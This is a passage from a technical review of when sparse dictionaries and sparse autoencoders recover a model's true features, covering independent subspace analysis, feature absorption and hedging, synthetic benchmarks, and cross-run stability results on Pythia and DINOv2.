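Earlier results on when such a decomposition is unique required all groups to have the same size. Theis (2006), in *Towards a general independent subspace analysis*, instead requires each group to be *irreducible*, meaning that no change of axes splits off an independent part. If the data have a finite covariance and no independent part is Gaussian, the decomposition is unique up to the order of the groups and an invertible transformation within each. Nobody has to specify the group sizes. Any Gaussian part forms one more group, whose axes are undetermined. The 2006 paper only sketches the proof. Gutch and Theis (2012), in *Uniqueness of linear factorizations into independent subspaces*, published a proof for any data with finite covariance, along with an algorithm based on it.

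ICA can sometimes find the groups even when its assumption of independent sources fails. Theis mixed a two-dimensional group with a separate single source and ran three ICA algorithms 100 times each. As expected, none recovered the mixing matrix, but two found the correct subspaces. Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz, in *Separation Theorem for Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions*, prove that running ICA and then grouping its outputs is enough to find the groups under certain conditions. One sufficient condition is that each group is two-dimensional and its distribution is unchanged by a 90-degree rotation. Twelve equally common months, evenly spaced around a circle, would meet this condition because the rotation moves each month three places. Seven weekdays arranged the same way would not meet it, though other conditions might cover them.

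ISA groups sources differently from methods based on sparsity. Two sources that are always active in the same samples are dependent whichever axes we use, because every combination of them is zero in the remaining samples. They therefore form an irreducible group, even if their amplitudes are independent when active. As discussed earlier, ICA can sometimes separate such a pair if we apply it only to the samples in which no other source is active.

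Both assumptions behind ISA are doubtful for features in superposition. The groups may well depend on each other. In the seven-source example, a text that mentions a weekday never mentions a dog, so weekdays and dogs can't be independent groups. If all the sources depend on each other, the whole data set is one irreducible group, and the theorem doesn't identify its parts.

The other assumption is that the mixture is square. Theis's theorem applies to any random vector, including an underdetermined mixture, but the answer may be trivial. With three independent, non-Gaussian speakers and two microphones, as in the party example, ISA returns a single two-dimensional group. Splitting it would require two independent outputs, with each voice absent from at least one of them, but each output can cancel only one of the three voices. The atoms are identifiable here by the theorems on overcomplete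 ICA, but they don't correspond to separate independent subspaces of the measurements.

Whether a network's groups of features overlap in this way may depend on how many dimensions it has. The toy networks in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) usually stored the groups in perpendicular subspaces. But in one run, where 40 features in four groups had to share ten dimensions, the two groups with the rarer features were in superposition, and the network reconstructed its inputs poorly.

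### Learning groups of unknown size

An overcomplete dictionary with unknown groups is easiest to learn when only one group is active per sample. Each sample then lies in the subspace of a single group, and the task is to sort the samples by subspace. *Blind Compressed Sensing Over a Structured Union of Subspaces* proves that the groups are identifiable in this case with high probability, even if some coordinates of each sample are missing, like pixels from an image. The answer is unique up to the order of the groups and an invertible transformation within each. The group sizes need not be known, as long as they stay within a chosen maximum. The proof assumes that we can test every way of assigning samples to groups, which is impractical. The paper's practical algorithm is only guaranteed to reach a local optimum.

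Rosenblum, Zelnik-Manor and Eldar (2010), in *Dictionary Optimization for Block-Sparse Representations*, allow several groups to be active at once. Their algorithm starts from an ordinary learned dictionary and alternates between two steps:

- **Form the groups.** Put each atom in a group of its own, then repeatedly merge the two groups that are active together in the most samples, as long as the result doesn't exceed a maximum size.
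- **Update the atoms.** For each group in turn, remove the contributions of all the other groups from the samples that use it, and fit the best subspace of the right dimension to what remains.

In experiments, this method found most of the true groups, while K-SVD, which ignores groups, often did not. There is no proof that the method recovers them in general. The merging rule sets no minimum for how often groups must occur together, so it keeps merging groups that rarely or never do until it reaches the size limit. The resulting group sizes may therefore reflect the chosen maximum more than the data. The rule would also readily merge "dog" with "animal", even though the data can determine the "animal" atom by itself.

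Group size must be limited, because one group that spans all m dimensions can reconstruct every sample. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) set a maximum group width and penalize groups for using more dimensions than they need, rather than fixing the size in advance. Their autoencoder, SASA, keeps only the few groups with the largest values for each sample.

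Single atoms can be a poor fit for a continuous feature. If only one atom may be active at a time, reconstructing every point on a circle to within 1% of its radius takes 158 atoms, whereas two would be enough if both could be active. Penalizing the absolute values of the coefficients encourages splitting the feature into more atoms even when several can be active at once. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that if a feature's values are spread evenly over a circle or sphere, and the penalty is small enough, adding any new direction within the feature's subspace lowers the objective. If Gupta and colleagues are right that weekdays lie along seven directions, splitting would not be a failure in that case, since a dictionary with one atom per day would match those directions.

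For SASA, the best solution provably assigns the whole feature to one group, which spans exactly the right subspace. The theorem covers only a single feature with evenly spread values and no other features present. Extending it to several features in superposition would require proving that the encoder selects the right groups, which the SASA paper leaves open.

In synthetic tests, the penalty only partly recovered the right sizes. Groups that matched eight-dimensional features used about 7.9 dimensions, but those that matched one-dimensional features used 4.2, down from 7.1 without the penalty.

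Dalili and Mahdavi also trained SASA on GPT-2 activations, with 4,096 groups of width six and 20 active at a time. For each of ten families of concepts, such as weekdays and countries, they picked the group that best detected the family and used its values to predict which member was present. The predictions were correct 86% of the time, compared with 69% for the best dictionary of single atoms with the same number of directions, though SASA's reconstructions were slightly worse. One group responded to days, months, years and seasons, with each category in its own region. An active group counts the same toward sparsity however many kinds of feature share it, so the training objective does little to separate them. A learned group may therefore contain several features that rarely occur together.

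None of these methods is designed for groups that share atoms. *Emergence of Topography and Complex Cell Properties from Natural Images* (Hyvärinen and Hoyer, 1999) introduced topographic ICA, which allows overlap. It arranges the sources on a grid, and every neighbourhood on the grid then acts as a subspace (Hoyer and Hyvärinen, 2000, *Independent Component Analysis and its Extensions as Models of Natural Image Statistics*). But the grid's layout is fixed in advance, so the method doesn't discover which groups overlap.

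Overlap between groups can help identifiability. Suppose that sources 1, 2 and 3 form one group and sources 3, 4 and 5 another, and that each group occurs with enough different combinations of other groups. Source 3 is then the only source common to every support that contains it, so the data determine its atom. For source 1, the data determine only the three-dimensional span of its group. The same definition of Cᵢ applies to separate, overlapping and nested groups, without any assumption about their sizes.

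The number of samples needed can also be modest. Suppose 4,096 sources form 2,048 pairs on a ring, and every sample activates a run of 20 neighbouring pairs. Then 41 samples from each of the 2,048 possible runs, or 83,968 samples in total, are enough to determine every pair's plane. As before, this assumes random values, no noise and restricted alternatives, and finding the subspaces would still require an impractical search. None of the methods above has both an efficient algorithm and a proof of recovery for overcomplete dictionaries in which several groups of unknown size are active at once.

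## What do sparse autoencoders recover from correlated features?

The theorems don't establish what a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does with correlated features in practice, so researchers test this on synthetic data, where they choose the true features and can compare them with the learned atoms. An SAE can get a feature wrong because the data don't determine it, because the training objective favours a wrong dictionary, or because the encoder or the training falls short of the best solution. It helps to know which, because no encoder can fix the first problem, where different dictionaries fit the data equally well.

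### How networks place correlated features

So far the mixing matrix A has been fixed in advance, but a neural network learns its own A, and the directions it learns depend on which features occur together. The toy networks that Elhage and colleagues studied in 2022 compress a vector of features s into x = As and reconstruct s as ReLU(Aᵀx + b), where ReLU sets negative values to zero. These networks tended to give correlated features perpendicular directions and anti-correlated features opposite ones. When there wasn't enough room for perpendicular directions, they placed correlated features side by side.

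Suppose two features, each with value 1 when active, must share one dimension, and ignore b. If their directions are opposite, the network reconstructs either feature perfectly when it is active alone, but the two cancel when both are active, giving a squared error of 2. If they share a direction, the best length for each atom is 1/√2. The network then reconstructs the pair perfectly, but it reconstructs a single active feature as half of each, giving a squared error of ½. For two equally common features, sharing a direction gives a lower average error once each is active in more than a third of the samples where the other is active.

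If two features share a direction, no method can separate them, because x contains only their sum. An SAE can separate two features with opposite directions if they are never active together, because its coefficients are nonnegative and it can use a separate atom for each. Perpendicular directions help because the atoms don't overlap. As we saw earlier, the more often two features occur together, the less their atoms can overlap if the true dictionary is to be a local minimum of the sparsity penalty.

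Most of the synthetic tests below leave this effect out. They use perpendicular or random directions regardless of which features are correlated.

### Feature absorption

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) created data from four features with perpendicular directions in 50 dimensions. Each feature had a value of 1 when active. One general feature was active in 25% of samples, and the other three were active in 5% each. When all four were independent, an SAE with four atoms learned them perfectly.

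They then made one of the rarer features occur only with the general one, while keeping the rarer feature's overall frequency at 5%. The SAE still learned the general feature's direction, but its coefficient was zero whenever the rarer feature was active. The rarer feature's atom became the sum of both features' directions. The SAE still learned the other two features perfectly.

This is the merging of "dog" with "animal" derived earlier. Merging lowers the pair's average penalty from 0.30 to 0.27 without making the reconstruction of any sample worse, so even a penalty weight of 0.00003 was enough to cause it.

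The underlying problem is that strict nesting makes the specific feature's direction unidentifiable. The merged dictionary then scores better on the objective because it is sparser. The encoder doesn't cause the problem, since it computes exactly the right coefficients for the merged dictionary.

This result depends on the strict hierarchy. If the specific feature appeared alone in just 1% of its samples, the merged atom would reconstruct those samples badly. The same penalty would then move the specific atom by less than a tenth of a degree, according to the earlier calculation for tilted atoms.

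We can test SAEs on spelling in a real language model because we know the right answers. Chanin and colleagues trained linear classifiers, called *probes*, to detect a word's first letter from the activations of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. They then compared the probes with the atoms of published SAEs. One atom appeared to mean "starts with S" but was inactive on the word "short", where a separate atom for "short" was active instead. The "short" atom's cosine similarity with the S probe was 0.12, about a fifth of the main atom's, but it was about five times as active.

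Setting this atom's coefficient to zero strongly reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. The effect largely disappeared when Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from the atom beforehand, so the atom carried the information about the letter. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. They think their measure underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where the main atom is completely inactive and one other atom clearly takes its place.

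### Feature hedging

Absorption occurs even when an SAE has enough atoms for all the features. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, studied SAEs with too few atoms. In their simplest experiment, a single atom had to represent two features. The features had perpendicular directions, and each had a value of 1 when active. Feature 1 was active in 25% of samples.

| Relation | Feature 2 active when feature 1 is | Feature 2 active when feature 1 is not | Learned atom |
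|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | Feature 1 only |
| Hierarchical | 20% | 0% | Feature 1 plus about a quarter of feature 2 |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | Some of feature 2 mixed in if the penalty is weak |
| Anti-correlated | 10% | 20% | A negative amount of feature 2 mixed in |

The reconstruction error causes this mixing, which they call *feature hedging*. If we ignore the ReLU and the sparsity penalty, fitting one atom and an offset amounts to finding the line closest to the data. The angle φ between this line and feature 1's direction satisfies

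tan 2φ = 2c/(v₁ − v₂),

where c is the covariance of the two features and v₁ and v₂ are their variances. In the hierarchical case, this predicts an atom with 0.25 times as much of feature 2 as of feature 1, which agrees with the experiment. The formula also predicts no mixing for independent features and a negative amount for anti-correlated ones.

Raising the penalty weight from 0.001 to 0.1 removed the mixing for positively correlated features, because a mixed atom is also active when feature 2 occurs alone, which adds to the penalty. A higher weight doesn't help in the hierarchical case, where feature 2 never occurs alone, or in the anti-correlated case, where the negative component doesn't make the atom active more often.

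When Chanin and colleagues gave the SAE a second atom, it recovered both the correlated and the anti-correlated features perfectly. The data were therefore enough to identify these features, and hedging arose because, with only one atom, a wrong atom gave a lower loss than the correct one. For hierarchical features, adding a second atom replaces hedging with absorption.

Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging in language models by adding 64 atoms to trained SAEs and continuing training. An old atom that had contained part of a feature should lose that part once the feature has its own atom. They measured how far the old atoms moved along the new ones and subtracted the movement expected along random directions. The effect was much larger in SAEs with at most 4,096 atoms, but was still present at 65,536, the largest size they tried. In one case they added a single atom, which responded to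 CSS stylesheets in web pages. The old atom that lost the most along the new atom's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used to link stylesheets.

### Too few or too many active atoms

An SAE with enough atoms can still mix features if it uses the wrong number of atoms per sample. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) tested this mainly with BatchTopK SAEs, which keep only the largest coefficients across a batch of samples, so the experimenter can set the average number of active atoms per sample, even to a non-integer value.

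Their smaller data set had five perpendicular features, each active in 40% of samples, so on average two were active at a time. The first feature was positively correlated with each of the other four. An SAE with two active atoms per sample learned all five perfectly. With an average of 1.8, the atoms for the other four features each gained a positive component along the first feature's direction, even though training had started from the true dictionary. When the correlations were negative, that component was negative.

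A larger data set had 50 features with random correlations and an average of 11 active at a time. An SAE with 11 active atoms learned the features correctly. With five active atoms, every atom mixed features together, but the SAE had a mean squared error of only 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary under the same limit. Since the SAE recovers the features with the right setting, the data are sufficient to determine them, and the objective causes the mixing. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when the number of active atoms is too low, the true dictionary isn't a local minimum of the expected error.

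Many researchers compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against the number of active atoms. The true dictionary would look worse than the mixed one on such a plot.

With 18 active atoms, many atoms were still correct but others were mixed, probably because a loose limit on active atoms lets some mixed dictionaries reconstruct the data as well as the true one and so score equally well on the objective.

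Training can also get stuck. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started with two active atoms and gradually raised the number to 11, many atoms remained wrong. Starting at 20 and lowering the number to 11 gave the correct features. Starting with too many active atoms therefore seems safer than starting with too few.

The right number of active atoms is unknown for a real model. In the synthetic data, the average absolute cosine similarity between learned atoms was lowest at the true number, because atoms that mix features share components, which makes them more similar. In Gemma-2-2B and another small language model, this measure rose sharply below about 200 active atoms. The SAEs were also most useful for classification at roughly that number. Many published SAEs use fewer than 100. But in some layers the measure was nearly flat over a wide range, so it is better at ruling out very low numbers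 than at finding the best one.

### Failures with independent features

SAEs can fail even when features are uncorrelated. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) assume independent, nonnegative features and an SAE that uses the transpose of its dictionary as the encoder, with no offsets or sparsity penalty. They prove that if overlapping features form opposite pairs or polygons, as in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, the true dictionary A minimises the reconstruction error. Even with this dictionary, the SAE's coefficients, ReLU(AᵀAs), can differ from the true coefficients s.

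One of their examples has the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) and the sources s = (0.5, 1, 0.8). The measurements are (0.5, 0.2), and the SAE's coefficients are (0.5, 0.2, 0). The second feature is the strongest, but its coefficient is smaller than the first's, and the third feature's coefficient is zero. A better encoder couldn't fix this, because the sources (0.5, 0.2 + t, t) give the same measurements for every t.

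The other example has s = (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) and three atoms 120 degrees apart. Equal amounts of these atoms cancel, so the measurements don't determine s here either. The encoder also fails to reconstruct the sample. It returns (0.3, 0, 0), although (0.4, 0.2, 0) would reconstruct it.

Cui and colleagues prove full recovery only in the limit of extreme sparsity, where each feature is almost always inactive and almost no sample has two active features. They assume that no two atoms have a positive inner product and show that the solution is unique if the SAE has exactly as many atoms as features.

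This condition is so strict partly because the features are independent. Suppose the atoms are grouped into opposite pairs or triangles, with different groups perpendicular to each other. The encoder is then exact whenever each group has at most one active feature, however many groups are active. A network that puts mutually exclusive features in the same group could therefore meet this condition with many active features per sample.

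In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) set out to measure when nested features, where one occurs only with the other, cause merging. The data had 256 features with random directions in 64 dimensions and strengths between 1 and 2. Without nesting, each feature was active independently with probability 1/32, so an average of eight were active per sample. Plascencia then varied the fraction of 128 feature pairs that were nested.

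None of the 200 SAEs in the main experiment recovered all the features, and none merged a nested pair by the study's criterion. The same was true of another 3,300 SAEs trained with a faster and more common method. The SAEs in the main experiment reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but on average they used 12 to 28 times as many active atoms as there were active features. In a typical setting, the median cosine similarity between a feature and its closest atom was only 0.5 to 0.7.

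The results were about as bad when all the features were independent, so co-occurrence can't be the main cause. In that case, the features are also non-Gaussian and no two atoms are parallel, so the distribution determines A, and identifiability isn't the problem either, at least with unlimited data. A random matrix of this size has spark 65, so if a sample has eight active features, no other set of eight or fewer atoms can produce it.

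The encoder is a plausible cause. If we project a sample onto the true directions, the overlap with active features gives each inactive feature a random value with a standard deviation of about 0.54. A threshold of 1 would wrongly activate about eight inactive features per sample, as many as are really active. A trained encoder may do somewhat better, but it still has to select the active features in one pass. Plascencia leaves open whether the encoder, the limited data or the path of training is responsible. Doubling the training time made almost no difference in the one setting tested.

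### A benchmark with thousands of features

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) introduced a larger test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. About 34 features are active per sample. The test arranges 10,880 of the features in 128 hierarchies, where a feature can be active only if its parent is, and siblings can't be active together. There are also weaker correlations among features in general. The standard test gives the SAE only 4,096 atoms, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer atoms than there are features.

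Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five kinds of SAE and used the F1 score to measure how well each atom's activity matched that of its closest true feature. The score is 1 if the atom is active in exactly the same samples as the feature. The best SAEs reached about 0.88, while supervised probes for the 4,096 most frequent features averaged 0.974. Since every feature in this data is a direction, they conclude that the shortfall comes from the SAEs and their training.

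That conclusion seems too strong. Every feature below the top of a hierarchy occurs only with its parent, so sparsity alone doesn't determine its direction. This applies to 10,752 of the 16,384 features, including most of the frequent ones. Nonnegative coefficients would narrow the range of possible directions if a strong child feature sometimes occurred with a weak parent. But in this benchmark the child's strength scales with the parent's, so a strong child rarely occurs with a weak parent. The probes avoid the problem because they are trained on labels that mark when each feature is active.

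Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also varied the correlations outside the hierarchies. Stronger correlations improved reconstruction for most SAEs but slightly lowered their F1 scores, and had mixed effects on how well the learned directions matched the true ones. They suggest that hierarchy and overlap between directions mattered more. But this test hardly covers strong correlations, because their procedure draws random correlations and shrinks them all if any feature's total is too large. By direct calculation, the typical correlation between the variables that decide which features are active is about 0.05 in the standard benchmark and only about 0.08 at the strongest setting.

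In another test, each feature's amplitude varied more. Every kind of SAE then learned directions closer to the true ones, which is consistent with the theorems that require amplitudes to vary. But the F1 scores fell, because weakly active features were hard to distinguish from overlap with other features.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same synthetic data to check whether the scores researchers compute for SAEs on language models reflect how well the SAEs recover true features.

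### Which remedies help?

A wider dictionary reduces hedging but makes absorption worse. In the two-feature experiments without a hierarchy, it removed hedging completely. In Plascencia's experiment, increasing the number of atoms from 256 to 512 raised the share of features with a closely matching atom from 0.1% to 3.6%. No change in the penalty or the amount of nesting produced as large a gain, but almost all the features still had no close match. In five of the 20 runs with 512 atoms, some features ended up with two atoms.

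*Matryoshka* SAEs address absorption by nesting smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. For example, the first 128 atoms have to reconstruct each sample as well as they can on their own, then the first 512, and so on. If the "animal" atom were inactive for dogs and the "dog" atom belonged only to a larger dictionary, the smaller dictionary would reconstruct dogs badly. But the smaller dictionaries are prone to hedging because they have too few atoms.

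In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues tried to balance the two errors by changing how much the smaller dictionaries count in training. Their test had a general feature and three specific ones, each active in 15% of the general feature's samples. Giving the inner dictionary a weight of 0.25 produced almost perfect atoms, but training had started from the correct solution. When the three frequencies were 2%, 20% and 50%, no single weight removed both errors. On Gemma-2-2B, SAEs with intermediate weights scored better than both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs on several benchmarks.

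Matryoshka SAEs also recovered features best on SynthSAEBench, despite their poor reconstruction. Their smallest inner dictionary had 128 atoms, the same as the number of hierarchies in the benchmark, which may have helped. Researchers wouldn't know that number for a real model. Nesting adds a preference for general atoms, which favours the intended dictionary if the true features form a hierarchy, but it doesn't make hierarchical features identifiable from the data.

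The number of active atoms is easier to correct. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate activation threshold for each atom. On the data with 50 features, they activated close to the correct number of atoms across a wide range of penalty weights. They also worked better than BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B when the number of active atoms was high.

Cui and colleagues propose changing the reconstruction error instead, so that measurements that mix more features count less. They report that this gives more interpretable features on language models. But reweighting can't restore information the measurements have lost, as in their example with opposite atoms.

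A more powerful encoder doesn't necessarily help either. *Matching pursuit* SAEs select one atom at a time and subtract its contribution before selecting the next, so each selection depends on the earlier ones. Plascencia cites work by Costa and colleagues in which this method found hierarchical structure that ordinary SAEs missed. On SynthSAEBench, matching pursuit gave the best reconstruction but recovered the true features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions so that the features overlapped more, its reconstruction improved but its atoms matched the true features less well. The encoder reduced the error by using chance overlaps between features, which the training objective rewards even when the atoms are wrong.

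## Do transformer activations meet the conditions?

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers have to test the conditions indirectly. They can measure the learned dictionary, although it may have properties the true one lacks, or they can train the same SAE several times and check whether the runs agree. Nelson and colleagues connect these two approaches with a theorem about when separately trained SAEs must agree.

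### When must two runs agree?

Two runs can find the same atoms and still disagree about the coefficients. The first section mentioned an impossibility theorem to this effect, which rests on a simple construction. For k = 2, choose a number κ between 0 and 1 and take the atoms

(1, 0), (0, 1), (1, κ) and (κ, 1),

with the last two rescaled to length one. Every point in the plane is a combination of the first two atoms and also of the last two. Two encoders can therefore share this dictionary and reconstruct the data equally well without ever using the same atoms.

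For larger k, the construction puts all the atoms in a single k-dimensional subspace. With k = 40, a dictionary of 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions would span only 40 of those dimensions, which no reasonable SAE does. The alternative coefficients may also be negative, which most SAEs don't allow. So although the theorem shows that stable atoms don't guarantee stable coefficients in general, it isn't evidence that real dictionaries have this problem.

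Nelson and colleagues also prove a stability theorem, which requires the following of both SAEs:

- For any two samples, the dictionary nearly preserves the length of every vector supported on the union of their supports. Squared lengths may change by a factor between 1 − δ and 1 + δ, for some δ below one.
- For every atom, there are two observed supports that have only that atom in common.
- Among samples with the same support, the coefficients vary freely enough to have a density on some region of k-dimensional space.
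- The reconstruction error has length at most ε for almost every sample, and ε is below a limit that depends on the other constants.

After reordering and sign changes, each atom of one SAE then lies within 2C₁η of an atom of the other, and the coefficient vectors of a sample differ by at most

2ε/√(1 − δ) + 2√k C₁η(B + ε)/(1 − δ).

Here B is the largest length of an activation, and

η = 2√k ε/(ζ√(1 − δ)), C₁ = 1 + 2/α, α = √(1 − (2δ/(1 + δ))²).

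The number ζ is large if k samples with the same support have very different directions. When ε is small, both bounds are proportional to ε.

The proof resembles Garfinkle and Hillar's. Suppose k well-spread samples share a support in the first SAE and also share one in the second. If the errors are small, the two supports must span nearly the same subspace. When two supports in the first SAE share only one atom, their spans meet in a line, so the matching supports in the second SAE must share an atom close to that line.

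The first condition is a relaxed form of the restricted isometry property (RIP), which Nelson and colleagues call the *approximate RIP*. The full RIP would have to hold for about 10¹⁷⁰ sets of 80 atoms. The approximate RIP has to hold only for unions of two supports that occur in the data, and Lu and Do's argument about pairwise sums involves only these unions. The resulting guarantee applies only to data with the same distribution as the training data.

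The second condition, *richness*, is stricter than the singleton intersection property. Suppose that four sources are active three at a time. The supports that contain source 1 are 123, 124 and 134, and only source 1 belongs to all three. The same is true for the other sources, so the singleton intersection property holds. But any two of these supports share two sources, so richness fails. (The paper also requires disjoint supports for every pair of atoms, but its computer-checked proof doesn't use them.)

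That computer check also exposed an error in the original third condition, which required one batch of k well-spread samples from each support. The second SAE might assign those samples to different supports, and then the proof can't compare the spans. Hillar and Sommer's counting argument handles the same problem by using many samples. Nelson and colleagues replaced the condition with the density requirement above, which ensures that some well-spread batch shares a support in both SAEs. The computer has not checked this last step.

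### How well did the runs agree?

Nelson and colleagues compared four versions of an SAE. TopK is the standard one. AbsTopK keeps the k coefficients with the largest absolute values, which can be negative. The "identifiable" version, iSAE, adds a penalty on overlap between atoms that a sample uses together. iSAE-ME replaces the encoder's single pass with five rounds, each correcting the previous coefficients.

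All the tests used 768 dimensions, 4,096 atoms and k = 40. There were two synthetic data sets, one with random true atoms ("i.i.d.") and one with clustered atoms ("mixture"). The real activations came from Pythia-160M, a small language model, and DINOv2, a vision model. After training each SAE with several random seeds, Nelson and colleagues matched the atoms between runs and computed these measures:

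- *Overlap* is the number of atoms active in both runs divided by the number active in either.
- *Difference* is the distance between the two coefficient vectors, relative to their average length.
- *Similarity* is the average absolute cosine similarity of matched atoms.
- *R* measures how much the atoms in a set overlap. For each atom, add up its squared cosine similarities with the others, then average over the set.

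The "pursuit" columns show results for the learned dictionaries with coefficients calculated by orthogonal matching pursuit instead of the encoders. This method adds one atom at a time and refits all the coefficients after each addition.

| Synthetic data | Squared error | Similarity | Overlap | Overlap (pursuit) | Difference | Difference (pursuit) | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| i.i.d., TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.172 | 0.882 | 0.786 | 0.098 |
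| i.i.d., AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.914 | 0.557 | 0.176 | 0.106 |
| i.i.d., iSAE | 0.318 | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.913 | 0.558 | 0.177 | 0.101 |
| i.i.d., iSAE-ME | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.020 | 0.012 | 0.102 |
| Mixture, TopK | 0.357 | 0.633 | 0.149 | 0.250 | 0.840 | 0.758 | 0.120 |
| Mixture, AbsTopK | 0.303 | 0.804 | 0.393 | 0.675 | 0.637 | 0.427 | 0.229 |
| Mixture, iSAE | 0.319 | 0.843 | 0.497 | 0.706 | 0.526 | 0.389 | 0.095 |
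| Mixture, iSAE-ME | 0.040 | 0.932 | 0.873 | 0.877 | 0.219 | 0.215 | 0.230 |

| Real activations | Squared error | Similarity | Overlap | Overlap (pursuit) | Difference | Difference (pursuit) | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.350 | 0.492 | 0.530 | 0.183 |
| Pythia, AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.398 | 0.212 | 0.292 | 0.183 |
| Pythia, iSAE | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.472 | 0.256 | 0.273 | 0.114 |
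| Pythia, iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.343 | 0.297 | 0.316 | 0.132 |
| DINOv2, TopK | 0.217 | 0.836 | 0.519 | 0.320 | 0.442 | 0.576 | 0.163 |
| DINOv2, AbsTopK | 0.235 | 0.862 | 0.524 | 0.374 | 0.424 | 0.462 | 0.159 |
| DINOv2, iSAE | 0.237 | 0.846 | 0.585 | 0.386 | 0.372 | 0.449 | 0.130 |
| DINOv2, iSAE-ME | 0.191 | 0.807 | 0.356 | 0.305 | 0.451 | 0.494 | 0.137 |

In the i.i.d. case, iSAE-ME is almost perfectly stable across runs, with an overlap of 0.997. On Pythia, it again has the lowest error, but its overlap is only 0.375, so two runs share about 22 of the 40 atoms active in a typical sample. AbsTopK has a higher error, but two of its runs share about 31 of the 40.

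Nelson and colleagues suspect that the runs on real activations get stuck in different local optima. But it's also possible that these activations have no unique 40-sparse explanation, and that a more flexible encoder finds more ways to fit them. The synthetic data can't show which is right because they contain no correlated features. Each sample starts with 4,096 independent Gaussian values and keeps the 40 largest in absolute value, so every combination of 40 features is equally likely. The mixture case clusters the features' directions but doesn't make some features more likely to occur together.

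The theorem doesn't explain the successful run either. With k = 40, the limit on ε is less than 0.7% of the length of the longest activation, even if every other constant takes its best possible value. With the value of ζ that the revised proof guarantees, the limit would be below 10⁻³⁹⁰⁰, because the proof allows for the second SAE to divide the samples from one support among 3 × 10⁹⁶ others. Nelson and colleagues scale the activations to length one, so the squared errors on Pythia correspond to residuals of about 40% of that length. The almost perfect synthetic run has residuals of about 3%, which is also too large. So the theorem's conditions are far from necessary, and large residuals don't show that an SAE is unstable.

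Stability also made little difference when Nelson and colleagues used individual atoms from the Pythia SAEs to detect known concepts. Accuracy was between 0.906 and 0.909 for all four versions.

### Are the activations sparse enough?

The identifiability theorems require samples that are exactly k-sparse, or nearly so. On Pythia, 40 atoms leave 15% to 18% of the activations' squared length unexplained. If these residuals were noise, they could make it impossible to recover the sources even with a known mixing matrix. With δ₂ₖ = 0.5, the earlier bound allows the error in the sources to be up to 2.8 times as long as the residual, or about as long as the coefficient vector.

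But a large residual doesn't necessarily mean that the activations aren't sparse. AbsTopK leaves a squared error of 0.318 on the synthetic samples, which are exactly 40-sparse, compared with 0.177 on Pythia's activations.

The multistep encoder reverses this order. It reduces the error almost to zero on the i.i.d. data but only to 0.148 on Pythia. This is better evidence that Pythia's activations aren't exact combinations of 40 atoms from a dictionary of 4,096, although poor training could also explain some of the gap. The activations might still be sparse in a larger dictionary, or with more active atoms per sample.

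Some learned atoms are active much more often than expected under a sparse model. The average atom in the Pythia SAEs is active in only 1% of samples, but Dorrell discusses a finding by Sun and colleagues (2025) that SAEs trained on Gemma 2 contain atoms active in 10% to 50%. These dense atoms tend to come in pairs that point in opposite directions, and the pairs disappear if the SAE allows negative coefficients.

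Dorrell explains the pairs by analyzing one-dimensional data. When the sparsity penalty is small, the best nonnegative dictionary represents a variable with one atom if the variable equals its minimum more than half the time. Otherwise it uses two opposite atoms, one for values above the median and one for values below. A pair of dense atoms may therefore represent a single quantity that is rarely zero, such as a position along an axis. Sparsity helps little in identifying such a quantity.

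The density of an SAE's atoms can also be a misleading measure of how dense the true features are. In Plascencia's synthetic experiments, the atoms were active far more often than the true features.

### Are the atoms well conditioned?

For 80 random atoms in 768 dimensions, the expected value of R is 79/768, or about 0.10. The TopK dictionary for Pythia has an R of 0.183, which corresponds to a typical cosine similarity of 0.048 between atoms, compared with 0.036 for random atoms. With the overlap penalty, R falls to 0.114. On average, the atoms that a sample uses together are therefore only slightly more similar than random directions.

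But R is an average, while the approximate RIP depends on the worst direction in each set. If two of 80 random atoms were identical, no method could tell their sources apart, yet R would rise only to about 0.13. An R below 0.013 would rule out such a pair, but even a random dictionary has an R about eight times that. Nelson and colleagues also calculate R from the 80 largest coefficients of a single sample, before the encoder discards half of them, rather than from pairs of observed supports. They do this partly to save computing time and partly to find the atoms most likely to interfere.

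Opposite atoms violate the condition because, if one sample uses an atom and another uses its opposite, the union of their supports contains two linearly dependent atoms. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a dictionary with opposite atoms, although they don't make the coefficients ambiguous in a nonnegative SAE that never uses both in the same sample.

We can also infer little about the true mixing matrix from these measurements. AbsTopK and iSAE have almost the same error on Pythia, but their values of R are 0.183 and 0.114. Dictionaries with quite different amounts of overlap can therefore fit the same activations almost equally well, and the training penalty largely determines which one we get.

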